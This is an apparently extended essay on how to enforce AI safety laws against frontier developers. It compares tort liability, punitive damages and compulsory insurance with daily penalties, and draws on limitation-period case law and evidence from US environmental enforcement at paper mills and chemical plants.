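### Escaping suit, and the cost of enforcement

Liability deters a company less than the table suggests if victims can't identify the company or can't sue it. If victims had an even chance of winning, the $20 million would fall to $10 million. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts already struggle to establish causation when AI contributes to a medical error under direct human supervision, and predicts that this will be harder when a system acts on its own across many fields. Someone who built a biological weapon with a model's help would probably have used other sources too, and might have used several companies' models.

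Smaller harms can be easier to trace. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they say its chatbot encouraged, and Ramakrishnan notes that their complaints allege in detail that the company rushed its safety testing. In its answer to one of these lawsuits, OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Such lawsuits can reveal internal company decisions that a routine inspection might miss.

Liability is clearly cheaper to run than regulation, because a court examines a company's precautions only after something has gone wrong, while an inspector must also examine companies that would never have caused harm. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that this gives negligence liability a built-in saving over regulation, so courts can afford to examine conduct in more detail. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, is therefore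 suited to very improbable events.

This argument faces the problem of payment, since no company could pay for the improbable events in question. The cost argument is also weaker because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Inspecting thousands of bakeries for a one-in-10,000 hazard would be wasteful, but a few million dollars a year for each frontier developer would be small beside $200 million in expected harm avoided.

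### The case for liability

So far the example has assumed that the $73 million program is the right precaution. Suppose a developer could instead lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points by spending $30 million a year to remove one dangerous capability from its models. Society would gain $500 million a year. Even a company with only $100 billion to lose would reduce its expected liability by $50 million a year, so it would go ahead without a regulator having to think of the idea first. A daily penalty for lacking the mandated program doesn't reward the company for this better precaution, and still obliges it to spend $73 million on the program.

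Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, builds on this advantage in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He was responding to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who saw tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the underlying problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes the related argument that rules written in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system.

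Liability can also discourage a company from taking up a dangerous activity at all. In the example, a developer with a perfect safety program still leaves a 0.08 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, or $800 million in expected harm. It owes no daily penalty for that remaining risk. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $80 million a year, which is too little to match the expected harm but might persuade it to delay a model of doubtful value. Shavell criticizes safety regulation in general on the same ground, because companies that follow the rules don't pay for the remaining expected harm from their activity.

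Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether this requires strict liability. Weil argues that negligence fails when no known precaution would have prevented a model's behavior. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury could find it negligent to release such a model in the first place, and I see no reason

 to doubt that some juries would. Drug companies already face claims of that kind over medicines too harmful to sell.

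### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail in the largest cases. In Noema, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Any award would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the toll rose further. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding the cost of such catastrophes to punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can still pay.

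In the running example, the company's assets would leave $900 billion of the catastrophe unpaid. At two chances in 10,000, the expected unpaid harm is $180 million a year. Suppose the failure that the program prevents also has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a near-miss, meaning a contained accident with modest damage. A court that added $18 billion to the damages for each near-miss would restore the missing $180 million a year. The program would then save the company $200 million a year, as much as it saves society, and the government would not need to specify what the program contains.

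To set that figure, a court would have to estimate both probabilities and then award $18 billion over an accident that did little damage. Current American law makes this difficult because it tightly limits punitive damages. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, lists those limits and the need to prove negligence as the law's two main shortcomings.

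The proposal also works only if near-misses happen. Weil concedes that it deters large incidents only when they are linked to smaller, more likely ones. A model that behaved well until it could do great damage would give courts nothing to punish beforehand. Another worry, raised in the discussion of Weil's summary, is that companies would work to eliminate the warning signs without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. The suggested remedy is to base the damages on how closely the two risks are correlated, which would be hard to measure. A daily penalty avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on an accident.

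Compulsory insurance also brings the cost forward, through premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that it has to be compulsory because a company has no interest in buying cover for losses it would never have to pay. For the $73 million program to be worthwhile, the company's own $100 billion and its insurance would have to total $365 billion, so it would need a $265 billion policy, which private insurers probably would not sell.

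The insurer must also be able to see how careful the company is. In Shavell's model, compulsory full coverage leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe precautions and set premiums to match. If they can't, companies take no care, because the premium is the same however careful they are and the insurer pays for all the harm. Shavell thought insurers could check safety equipment more easily than conduct such as staff training. An incident-response team is mostly a matter of conduct, so an insurer would need much the same audits as a regulator.

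Weil's current framework includes strict liability, punitive damages, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026).

### Using both

Shavell's model of joint use explains when a government should combine regulation and liability. The regulator can't tell which companies are riskiest, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability leads the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability.

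This works only if companies have enough to lose. When they have very few assets or are very unlikely to be sued, none of them exceeds the standard, and liability adds nothing. A developer with $100 billion in assets may be in that position if it causes a $1 trillion catastrophe, but not if it is sued over one death. The model therefore supports requiring a demanding safety program for catastrophic risks, without relaxing it because developers can also be sued, and giving courts a larger role in smaller harms.

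Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from uncertainty rather than poverty. They find that negligence alone works badly under uncertainty, and that adding a safety standard can correct the problem. As in Shavell's model, the standard should be lower than if it were used alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the argument needs one mild additional premise. The uncertainty is considerable in AI, where courts have few established practices against which to judge reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests that public safety standards could supply some, because a court might treat a developer's failure to follow them as evidence of negligence, even if they are voluntary.

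The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, combines the approaches in a model bill. Frontier developers would face strict liability, private lawsuits and civil penalties sought by attorneys general, and could not use contracts to shift their liability to others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes giving developers that join a private oversight scheme protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. If the catastrophe in the example came from misuse, this protection would remove the $20 million incentive, and oversight would have to supply all $73 million.

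Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a serious argument for such protection. They model courts and regulators that both make mistakes, and find that replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient when an activity's benefits to society exceed the harm expected from too little care. An AI model that speeds up medical research might qualify. The case for protecting a developer from liability for a catastrophe is weaker, because that liability is already too small.

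### What the models assume

Shavell's model of the joint use of regulation and liability assumes that companies obey the standard, because they must meet it before they can operate. Daily penalties exist because some companies may not obey. The model also assumes that companies are indifferent to risk, but a developer racing its competitors might accept a small chance of ruin for a large chance of leading the industry. Finally, it treats each company as a single decision-maker, although the executive who saves money by keeping a post empty may have left before anyone imposes a penalty.

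A deeper difficulty is that nobody knows whether a safety program lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points or by 0.005, and it would take thousands of years of accident records to find out. The program costs $73 million a year and would prevent $200 million in expected harm at the higher figure but only $50 million at the lower one, so requiring it would waste $23 million a year if the lower figure is correct. The daily penalty would be the same in either case, and the company would buy the program in both.

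Liability is less exposed to this mistake because it does not require anyone to choose the program in advance. The case for a daily penalty therefore assumes that the government has required the right program, which the mathematics can't establish. The government must also be able to recognize that program. If a $5 million set of documents would satisfy the inspector, the developer in the example would save $68 million a year by choosing the documents, and the chance of catastrophe would not change.

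## Theory: detection, delay and which days count

A daily penalty matters to a company on a given day only if the government might later fine it for that day. That depends on how soon someone discovers that the safety program is missing and how far back the law lets the government count violation days.

### When having a program is cheaper

Suppose a company saves c for each day it has no safety program, and expects to pay f for each such day that the government charges. Discovery comes at a constant rate of λ per year, and the government can then charge for days up to L years back. Take any single day without a program. The company escapes paying for it only if nobody discovers the gap during the next L years, and at a constant rate the chance of that is e^(−λL), where e is about 2.718. The chance of paying for the day is therefore 1 − e^(−λL), and having a program is cheaper when

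f(1 − e^(−λL)) > c.

This is Becker's condition, with the probability written out for a violation that continues over time. The safety program in the earlier example cost $73 million a year, so c is $200,000 a day. A detection rate of 0.2 per year means a gap goes unnoticed for five years on average. At 0.7, a gap has about a 50% chance of being discovered each year, roughly what an annual audit would achieve if it caught half of all gaps.

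| Look-back period | Daily sum needed, detection rate 0.2 | Daily sum needed, detection rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 years | $316,000 | $206,000 |
| 1 year | $1.1 million | $397,000 |
| 90 days | $4.2 million | $1.3 million |
| None: counting starts at notice | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

The sum the company expects to pay, f, may be less than the statutory maximum. With a five-year look-back, an expected penalty of $1 million a day looks more than sufficient. But if $1 million were the maximum and courts assessed 19 percent of it, as in the Gwaltney water-pollution case, the company would pay about $193,000 a day, which is too little even with no limit on the look-back. Fear of other liability reduces the penalty needed. In the earlier example, that liability was worth $20 million a year, which would reduce the sum needed with a five-year look-back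 to about $230,000 a day.

In the last row, no penalty accrues for days before the notice, so the company does best by waiting. At a detection rate of 0.2, it would wait five years on average and save $365 million, then build the program when the notice arrived.

The formula leaves out some things that help the company, such as the value of paying later. If the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year and the government adds no interest, the $316,000 rises to about $386,000.

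It also assumes that the evidence survives, which matters far more. Suppose the developer goes without a program for 200 days and then starts one, under a penalty of $1 million a day. If old records can still expose the gap for five years, the expected penalty is about $120 million and the expected saving from the delay is about $38 million. If starting the program erases the evidence, so that only an inspection during the 200 days could reveal the gap, the expected penalty falls to about $10 million and the delay becomes profitable. Penalties for past days therefore need to be backed by a duty to keep records that carries its own penalty. The FRONTIER Act imposes a record-keeping duty but sets no separate penalty for breaking it.

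Suppose instead that the government can impose a $1 million fine per violation until five years after the breach ends. For a company already in undetected breach, one more day adds about $200 to the expected fine but saves the company $200,000. The expected fine per day falls as the gap lengthens, from about $3,350 for a 200-day gap to about $470 for a five-year gap. To deter a company that planned to continue until caught, the fine would have to exceed $365 million, which would be far out of proportion to a one-month gap.

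### Large penalties or frequent inspections

Judging by the table, a government can make up for a low detection rate with a higher penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the argument for this, which they trace to Becker. If the fine is below the most an offender can pay, the government can raise it at no cost and inspect less often, which saves money on inspections while keeping the expected fine the same. In their basic model, the best fine is therefore always the largest possible one.

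A company's assets limit how large a penalty it can pay. At a detection rate of one in a thousand, deterring the developer would take a penalty of about $40 million a day, which would total $73 billion after five years. At one in two thousand, the total would be $146 billion, more than the $100 billion that the developer in the earlier example had to lose. A company can also lower this limit by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of the economics of enforcement, describes evidence that large American corporations have done this with their riskiest activities. A daily penalty on a subsidiary that trains models but owns little would soon exceed what could be collected, unless the law also reached the parent company.

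Risk aversion is another reason for restraint. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 1979 that when people dislike risk, the best policy may be a smaller fine and a higher chance of paying it, because exposure to even a small chance of ruin harms them. This argument is weaker for a company with thousands of diversified shareholders than for an individual, but inspectors' mistakes strengthen it, because a company with a sound program then also risks ruin. Mistakes also weaken deterrence. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a fine loses 30 percent of its deterrent effect if examiners miss a fifth of real violations and wrongly report violations by a tenth of innocent parties. Error rates for AI could well be higher, since judging whether a safety program works is harder than checking whether a factory has a filter.

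Economists call the third limit marginal deterrence. Once a company has decided to break a rule, how badly it breaks it depends only on how much each further step adds to the penalty. Suppose a law charged $1 million a day but capped the total at $100 million. From day 101, waiting longer would add nothing to the penalty. Bankruptcy has the same effect, and so does a flat charge that is the same for one missing test as for a missing program. A developer already paying $1 million a day over one missing test would save money by dropping the rest of its program.

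Large penalties can also make violations harder to find. Heyes summarizes a model in which polluting companies spend money to make themselves harder to inspect, for example by setting up "sanitized areas" that exist only to pass inspections. More frequent inspections or higher penalties encourage more of this spending, and pollution can get worse. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect, because they make the spending less useful. The equivalent at an AI developer might be one well-run set of tests that every inspector is shown. If the model is right, a few auditors with full access to internal records would work better than many short visits.

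A penalized company can also hire lawyers to reduce what it pays, and a larger penalty gives it more reason to do so. In Clifford Nowell and Jason Shogren's model of illegal dumping, which Heyes describes, raising the fine can therefore increase dumping, while making legal disposal cheaper always reduces it. For safety programs, that suggests reducing the program's cost, c. If governments supplied shared tests that halved this cost, the daily penalty needed would also halve, to about $158,000 with a five-year look-back.

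All of this favors frequent and thorough inspection for frontier AI, since the small number of developers keeps the cost down.

### Admitting a gap or hiding it

A government can also let companies report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell show that this saves money without weakening deterrence if companies that confess pay a guaranteed penalty equal to, or just below, the one they would expect on average if they kept quiet. A company facing a one-in-four chance of a $100 million penalty would confess if that meant paying $25 million. Its expected penalty for breaking the rule stays the same, and the government doesn't have to find the violation.

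With daily penalties, the reduced charge for confessing also needs a lower limit. Suppose the developer discovers on day 200 that it has never had a working program, and quietly fixes this. At $1 million a day, with a detection rate of 0.2 and a five-year look-back, it now expects to pay about $122 million for those 200 days, so it will confess only if the charge is lower than that. But it has saved $40 million by not having a program. If the charge were less than those savings, a company could profit by deliberately skipping the program and then confessing. The charge therefore has to be between $40 million and $122 million. At a detection rate of 0.05, the expected penalty is only about $42 million, which leaves little room above the $40 million saved. At much lower rates, no discount can both encourage confession and deter the violation.

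The EPA's Audit Policy of 1995 follows this logic in part. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, explains that a facility that meets nine conditions avoids the punitive part of the penalty but still owes the economic benefit it gained. Kaplow and Shavell had complained that discounts for confession were often too modest, but under this policy, 97 percent of the disclosures from 2001 to 2005 for which Stafford had penalty data ended with a complete waiver. Still, only about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities regulated by the EPA disclosed violations in 2005, and an analysis of the early years found that most disclosures concerned reporting and recordkeeping.

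If an AI law copied the EPA's conditions for a penalty discount, many of the cases that matter would not qualify. A facility must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, so a developer that knew from the first day that it had no on-call team would have only the first 21 days to disclose. The discovery must also be voluntary, so a developer would get no discount for a gap found in a legally required annual audit, which is the kind of audit the FRONTIER Act relies on.

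Without a discount, a daily penalty gives the developer a reason to hide what it finds. On day 200, keeping the gap secret for good is worth $122 million to the developer, compared with about $630,000 under a $1 million per-violation fine. Because the penalty grows each day, it discourages further delay but also increases the incentive to conceal past delay. This makes the FRONTIER Act's omission of whistleblower protections more harmful.

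Concealment can also discourage repair. Heyes describes a model by John Livernois and C. J. McKenna in which a factory's pollution-control machine has come unplugged. Reporting the fault means plugging the machine back in. If the penalty for the fault is too harsh, nobody reports it and more machines stay unplugged. A safety program is hard to start in secret because the company has to hire people and sign contracts. If this alerted the regulator, starting the program would turn a probable penalty into a certain one, so the developer might not start it. A lower penalty for companies that report and repair would remove that reason to wait, provided the penalty for staying silent remained high.

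### Targeting companies with a bad record

Heyes reports that Connecticut recorded about 800 known violations of environmental rules in an average year, and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221. Yet most American companies seemed to comply most of the time. In 1988 Winston Harrington proposed a model to explain this, in which the regulator keeps two lists of companies. It rarely inspects companies on the ordinary list, and if it finds a violation, it moves the company to the target list without a penalty. It inspects companies on the target list often and charges the maximum penalty for violations. A company can return to the ordinary list only by passing an inspection.

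Suppose the maximum penalty for lacking the $73 million program is $100 million a year. Inspectors visit a targeted company with a probability of one half each year, so its expected penalty is $50 million. That is less than the program costs, so a company looking only one year ahead would not comply. But passing an inspection also brings years of lenient treatment on the ordinary list. If inspectors reach companies on that list one year in five, and companies value next year's dollar at 90 cents, being on it is worth about $179 million more than being a persistent violator on the target list. A targeted company that complies has an even chance of moving to the ordinary list next year, which is worth about $80 million today. Together with the $50 million expected penalty it avoids, this makes complying worth up to about $130 million a year, so the company would pay $73 million for the program.

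But this company complies only while it is on the target list, about two years in seven. It spends the other five without a program and never pays a penalty. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that targeting has no advantage when the goal is full compliance, because the threat of the target list does not affect a company that never breaks the rules. For full compliance, companies on the ordinary list must expect a penalty greater than the cost of compliance, just as they would with no lists.

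Partial compliance may be acceptable for thousands of factories whose pollution adds up, but it makes little sense for a danger that a single developer could cause in one of its five years out of compliance. The model also rests on strong assumptions. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) finds that the result may not hold when companies differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. Participants in a laboratory test reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) responded less sharply than the model predicts.

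Part of the idea does carry over, because a regulator could inspect every developer thoroughly and still reward good conduct with something other than forgiveness, such as less frequent paperwork. Stafford adds self-reporting to Harrington's model and finds that lenient future treatment leads companies to look for accidental violations and disclose them. But it can increase or reduce deliberate violations, and under some reasonable conditions companies report accidental violations instead of ending their deliberate ones.

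### Five years, counted from the violation

For federal penalties in the United States, L is usually five years. *Time for commencing proceedings* (28 U.S.C. § 2462, 2021) requires the government to start an action for a civil penalty within five years "from the date when the claim first accrued", unless Congress provides otherwise. This limit would apply to a federal AI law that didn't set its own.

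The Supreme Court has refused to extend the five-year limit. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued in April 2008 over an alleged fraud that ended in August 2002. It argued that the clock should start only when it discovered the fraud, or reasonably could have. According to FindLaw's summary of the ruling, the Court held that the clock starts when the fraud occurs. Victims who sue for compensation often get a later start, but the Court reasoned that an agency whose purpose is to root out fraud has many legal tools for finding it, as Pillsbury's *Supreme Court Finds No Fraud Exception to Five-Year Statute* explains. It would be harder to argue that a new AI office with few investigators has such tools, yet it would face the same deadline. In 2017 the Court also applied the limit to orders that make a wrongdoer give up illegal profits. Rauh and Rauh note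 that both decisions were unanimous.

Because the government must sue within the five years, its own investigation uses up part of the look-back period. If it needs 18 months to build a case, L is effectively three and a half years, and the daily sum the developer must expect rises from $316,000 to about $397,000. State periods can be even shorter. California's Code of Civil Procedure generally allows one year to sue for a statutory penalty owed to the state, and for one year the sum in the table exceeds $1 million. Congress could remove the problem by writing a longer period into an AI law, or by pausing the period while a developer conceals a violation.

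### Is a missing program like a missing permit?

So far we have assumed that each day of violation has its own five-year limitations period, so a developer that has lacked a program for eight years can be penalized for the last five. But a court might decide that the violation happened once, on the first day, and that a single five-year period began then. Once that period ended, the developer could never be penalized for the violation, even if it still had no program.

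The difference affects what a developer does well before the five years are up. With a single clock, a penalty of $1 million a day and a detection rate of 0.2, the chance of paying for a given day starts at 63 percent and falls to zero by the end of the fifth year. It drops below 20 percent after a little less than four years without detection, and from then on going without a program costs the developer less than starting one.

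Federal courts have split over this question under the Clean Air Act, which requires a company to get a permit before it builds or modifies a major source of pollution. In the Eighth Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Otter Tail Power Company, et al* (2010), an environmental group sued in 2008 over modifications to a coal plant, the last made in 2001. The court held that the permit rules were conditions on construction, not operation, so the violation ended when the work was finished and the penalty claim came too late. The Seventh Circuit agreed in 2013. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, it started the time limit for suing "when construction commences without a permit in hand." Piatt (2013), in *United States v. EME Homer City Generation, L.P*, counts the Third and Eleventh Circuits on the same side.

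The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in 2007. Environmental groups had sued the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, over work on a plant in Clinton, Tennessee, in 1988. The trial court dismissed the case as filed too late, but the appeals court reversed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Parks Conservation Association, et al. v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2007) describes the theory, which the Chamber opposed, as a continuing obligation not to violate the act. The same groups sued the same company in the Eleventh Circuit and lost. The Sixth Circuit's ruling may not apply widely. The lawyer Brian Rosenthal (2010) points out that it may depend on Tennessee's own air-quality plan, which allowed a company to get its permit after construction.

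The plaintiffs who lost did so even though the Clean Air Act also sets penalties by the day, because a daily rate only helps if the violation is still going on. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "each day during which a violation continues" does not settle whether a given violation is continuing. That depends on which duty the developer broke.

The duty to "implement" and "comply with" a safety framework looks much more like a rule about operation. A developer has to staff its incident-response team every day, and it breaks the rule again each day it doesn't. The bill's registration penalty is even more clearly about operation, because it applies to operating a frontier model without a current filing. A missing safety program should therefore count as a continuing violation, even under the reasoning in *Otter Tail*.

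Skipping one part of a program may not count as a continuing violation. Suppose a framework promises a test for biological-weapons risk before each release, and the developer skips it in 2028 and keeps selling the model until 2034. The developer would argue that the test was due before release, just as the power company's permit was due before construction, and that the deadline for suing passed in 2033. The government would reply that the developer has been violating its framework ever since the release. The developer has the better chance, judging by the Clean Air Act cases. That result is awkward because an untested model exposes the public to risk for as long as people can use it.

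When the Sierra Club sued an Oklahoma utility over a boiler, the court held that the claim was too late. A dissenting judge argued that the company had still been building without a permit less than five years before the suit. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, agreed with the dissent that this distinguished the case from those about operating a finished plant. The MGKF Litigation Blog notes that the court also dismissed the Sierra Club's request for an injunction because it rested on the same facts.

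Congress could avoid the argument by forbidding developers to operate a model on any day when they have not completed the required tests, instead of only requiring the tests before release. Running an overdue test would then end the violation, so a developer would have a reason to run it even years late.

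## Observational studies: how polluting plants respond to penalties

American environmental law has let the government fine polluters by the day since the 1970s, so polluting plants provide the longest record of how companies behave under daily penalties. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because the EPA seldom collects close to the daily maximum.

### Daily maximums and what the EPA charges

EPA's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2025) raised the maximum penalty a court can impose to $124,426 a day under the Clean Air Act and $68,445 a day under the Clean Water Act. Both maximums started at $25,000. They normally rise with inflation each January, but the 2025 government shutdown left agencies without the price data for the adjustment, so White House budget director Russell Vought told them in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026) to keep using the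 2025 figures.

The EPA can also impose a penalty itself, without suing. This is quicker, but the law then limits the total.

| Violation | Maximum per day in court | Maximum per day if the EPA imposes it | Limit on the EPA's total | Day the limit is reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act rules, including risk management plans | $124,426 | $59,114 | $472,901 | 8th |
| Clean Water Act discharge permits | $68,445 | $27,378 | $342,218 | 13th |
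| Clean Water Act oil-spill prevention rules | $59,114 | $23,647 | $295,564 | 13th |

When the EPA penalizes a Clean Air Act violation on its own authority, the total reaches a cap after eight days at the full daily rate, and further days add nothing. The EPA needs the Justice Department's agreement to exceed the cap or to go back more than 12 months. For the hypothetical developer's 200-day gap, the maximum penalty would be about $24.9 million in court but only $472,901 from the agency. If an AI law put a similar cap on an agency's daily penalties, the penalty for any long breach would amount to a one-off fine.

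In practice, the EPA starts from a formula rather than from the maximum penalty. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) describes the formula's two parts for air pollution: the economic benefit of noncompliance and a component called gravity. Gravity depends on how far the plant exceeded its limit, how toxic the pollutant was, how sensitive the surroundings are and how long the violation lasted. The EPA then adjusts gravity for factors such as the plant's past violations.

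The part of a penalty that recovers the violator's economic benefit grows with every day of delay. A plant that installs a $1 million filter a year late gains a year's return on the $1 million and saves a year's running costs. The part based on gravity, or the seriousness of the violation, grows much more slowly. Under the EPA's 1991 policy for factories and power plants, once a violation had lasted more than a year, each further six months added $5,000, or about $27 a day, when the statutory maximum was $25,000 a day.

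If a regulator treated the hypothetical developer this way, it would charge the $5.5 million the company saved by not staffing its incident-response function, plus a gravity component that hardly depended on the violation's 200-day length. At the earlier example's 63 percent chance of paying for any given day, the gravity component would have to equal at least 58 percent of the economic benefit, or about $3.2 million, before staffing the function became cheaper. A penalty that recovers the savings and adds a token sum makes compliance cheaper only if the government catches nearly every violator.

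Fines on paper mills suggest how far penalties can fall below the legal maximum. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large mills, which had 423 recorded violations of monthly limits from 1988 to 1996. Regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000, less than the federal maximum at the time for two days of violation. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000.

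Polluters usually spend far more on the pollution controls the government requires than on fines. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, EPA actions in fiscal year 2011 required companies to spend about $19 billion on pollution control, more than 100 times the $168 million they had to pay in fines. A plant manager who fears the EPA may mostly fear being ordered to install equipment. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would not create a similar threat for developers, because it does not require them to carry out recommended corrections.

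### Section 120: charging exactly what the company saved

In 1977, Congress added section 120 to the Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. § 7420), which bases the penalty on how much the polluter gains by delaying compliance. Judge Abner Mikva, writing for a federal appeals court in 1983, called it an innovative way to recoup the benefits of failing to comply. After the EPA sends a notice of noncompliance, the plant calculates its own savings, including the equipment it has not bought and the operating costs it has not paid. It then pays that amount every quarter until it complies.

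This approach is attractive for AI because the penalty adjusts to the cost of the skipped program, so Congress would not have to guess a single figure that suits programs of different costs. A developer that skipped a $73 million program would pay $200,000 a day, and one that skipped a $10 million function about $27,000.

Section 120 is weak against hidden violations, however, because the charge starts only with the notice. Even then, a company that pays exactly what it saves is no worse off for waiting. These weaknesses mattered less for the large smokestacks that Congress had in mind, since regulators generally knew which ones lacked controls. They would matter more for AI companies, because outsiders can't see violations such as an unstaffed on-call rota.

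The EPA has rarely used section 120. Congress wanted the rules by February 1978, and companies were still fighting them in court five years later. A regulator also needs a credible price for whatever the company failed to buy. A coal plant scrubber has a credible price, but two experts' estimates of the cost of an adequate AI safety program might differ by tens of millions of dollars.

### Penalties for a missing plan

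Two environmental programs penalize companies for lacking a safety plan even if nothing has leaked or exploded, so they are the closest parallel to a penalty for a missing AI safety program.

Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that holds more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must have a risk management plan. It must estimate how its worst accident would affect the neighborhood, run a program to prevent accidents, prepare an emergency response, and file the plan with the EPA every five years. Under the Clean Water Act, a site that stores more than 1,320 gallons of oil above ground, and could spill it into navigable waters, must have a spill-prevention plan and physical barriers to contain a leak. The site keeps the spill-prevention plan on its premises, so the EPA usually learns that one is missing only when an inspector asks for it.

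The law lets the government charge by the day for either failure, but the EPA often settles minor cases for a flat sum. For years its inspectors used a form that listed a fixed penalty for each spill-prevention violation. The penalty for having no plan was $1,500, however long it had been missing. Flat penalties save the agency time, and they may be all that a small business unaware of the rule deserves. But they give a company that knows the rule little reason to write a plan before an inspector arrives.

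Penalties for inadequate safety plans may also leave out hazards that the plans don't have to cover, as a case in West, Texas, shows. In 2006 the EPA fined West Fertilizer, a fertilizer dealer, $2,300 because its risk management plan did not meet federal standards. The fine was about 7 percent of the maximum for a single day, which was then $32,500. By 2011 the company had a plan on file whose worst case was a leak of ammonia gas. In April 2013 a fire at the site set off a store of ammonium nitrate, which was not on the list of chemicals the plan had to cover, and the explosion killed 15 people.

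A larger penalty might have produced a more careful plan, but it would still have covered only ammonia. An AI safety framework has the same weakness if the law or the developer lists the wrong dangers.

Tyson Foods paid a much larger penalty than West Fertilizer and had to do much more. Ammonia escaped from refrigeration systems at its plants eight times between 2006 and 2010, injuring several people and killing one. In a 2013 settlement over its accident-prevention programs, the company agreed to pay $3.95 million, test its pipes, and hire outside auditors for the refrigeration systems at 23 plants. The penalty was still less than a third of the $13.7 million that one violation at one plant would have drawn if charged for a year at the $37,500 daily maximum then in force. The audits and repairs were probably the more valuable part of the settlement, but they came after the releases, so the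 case provides little evidence of what a penalty can achieve before anyone is hurt.

### Inspections and fines at paper mills

Much of the research on whether penalties change behavior concerns pulp and paper mills. They discharge more of the common water pollutants than any other American industry and operate in many states. The large ones must report their discharges every month, so researchers can see violations that no inspector found.

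In an early study, published in 1990, Wesley Magat and W. Kip Viscusi followed 77 mills in the first half of the 1980s. They estimated that an inspection reduced a mill's discharge of organic waste by about 20 percent, but they did not look at fines.

Shimshack and Ward studied whether fining one mill changes how other mills in the same state behave. They used nearly 33,000 observations from monthly reports between 1990 and 1996 to estimate how the chance of a violation depended on recent fines and inspections in the state. The chance of a violation fell by about 64 percent at mills across the state in the year after a fine, and the reduction was about 27 percent in the second year. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

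Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Mill managers don't know how strict their regulator is, so they learn from what happens to other mills. Formal warnings and administrative orders without a fine had no detectable effect. One more inspection had some effect, but much less than one more fine.

This striking result rests on 24 fines by eight regulators. Inspectors may visit mills they already suspect, so the researchers used inspections of other mills in the same month to separate out general changes in the inspection rate. They made no similar correction for the timing of fines, because a fine typically came more than five months after the violation. But a regulator may be more likely to fine a mill after an unusually bad year, which tends to be followed by a better one anyway. It may also impose a fine as part of a wider crackdown. In either case, the fine would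 look more effective than it was.

Another uncertainty is that the records do not link each enforcement action to a particular violation, as Kang and Silveira point out. Shimshack and Ward counted a fine if the mill had exceeded its limits in the previous year. This match was correct for the few fines whose legal records they could trace.

After a fine, the mills might have reported less pollution without actually polluting less. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing reports from months with and without an inspector present, and found no significant difference. An employee could go to prison for lying in a report, whereas exceeding the limit cost the company money. AI bills that penalize false statements no more heavily than a missing program lack this difference in penalties.

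In *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward found that even mills already well below their limits cut their discharges further after regulators fined someone else. This makes it less likely that fines only improve paperwork. Gray and Shimshack's 2011 review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, concludes that enforcement reduces emissions as well as recorded violations. Gray answered "definitely yes" to the question of whether penalties significantly improve compliance, according to The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Enforcement to Reduce Pollution*.

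These findings favor imposing penalties on AI developers over threatening large penalties. A $1 million fine that a state collects from one developer may improve compliance more than a $200 million maximum fine that it has never imposed.

### Fines that rise with a plant's record

Blundell and colleagues studied air pollution in a much larger sample, 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. About 96 percent of plants complied in a typical quarter. The EPA could classify serious or repeat offenders as "high priority violators", which brought more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. A plant could leave this category only by resolving all its violations.

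One Texas refinery entered the category in 2011 after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and a pipeline leaked benzene. The next year it had a minor release similar to earlier ones, and the regulator doubled the fine because the refinery was in the category. The refinery left the category in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

The EPA used such escalation everywhere, so the researchers could not observe what happens without it. They used the plants' choices to estimate how much fines, inspections and investments cost the plants, and then simulated other policies. The sums below are averages per plant per quarter across all plants, the great majority of which owed nothing.

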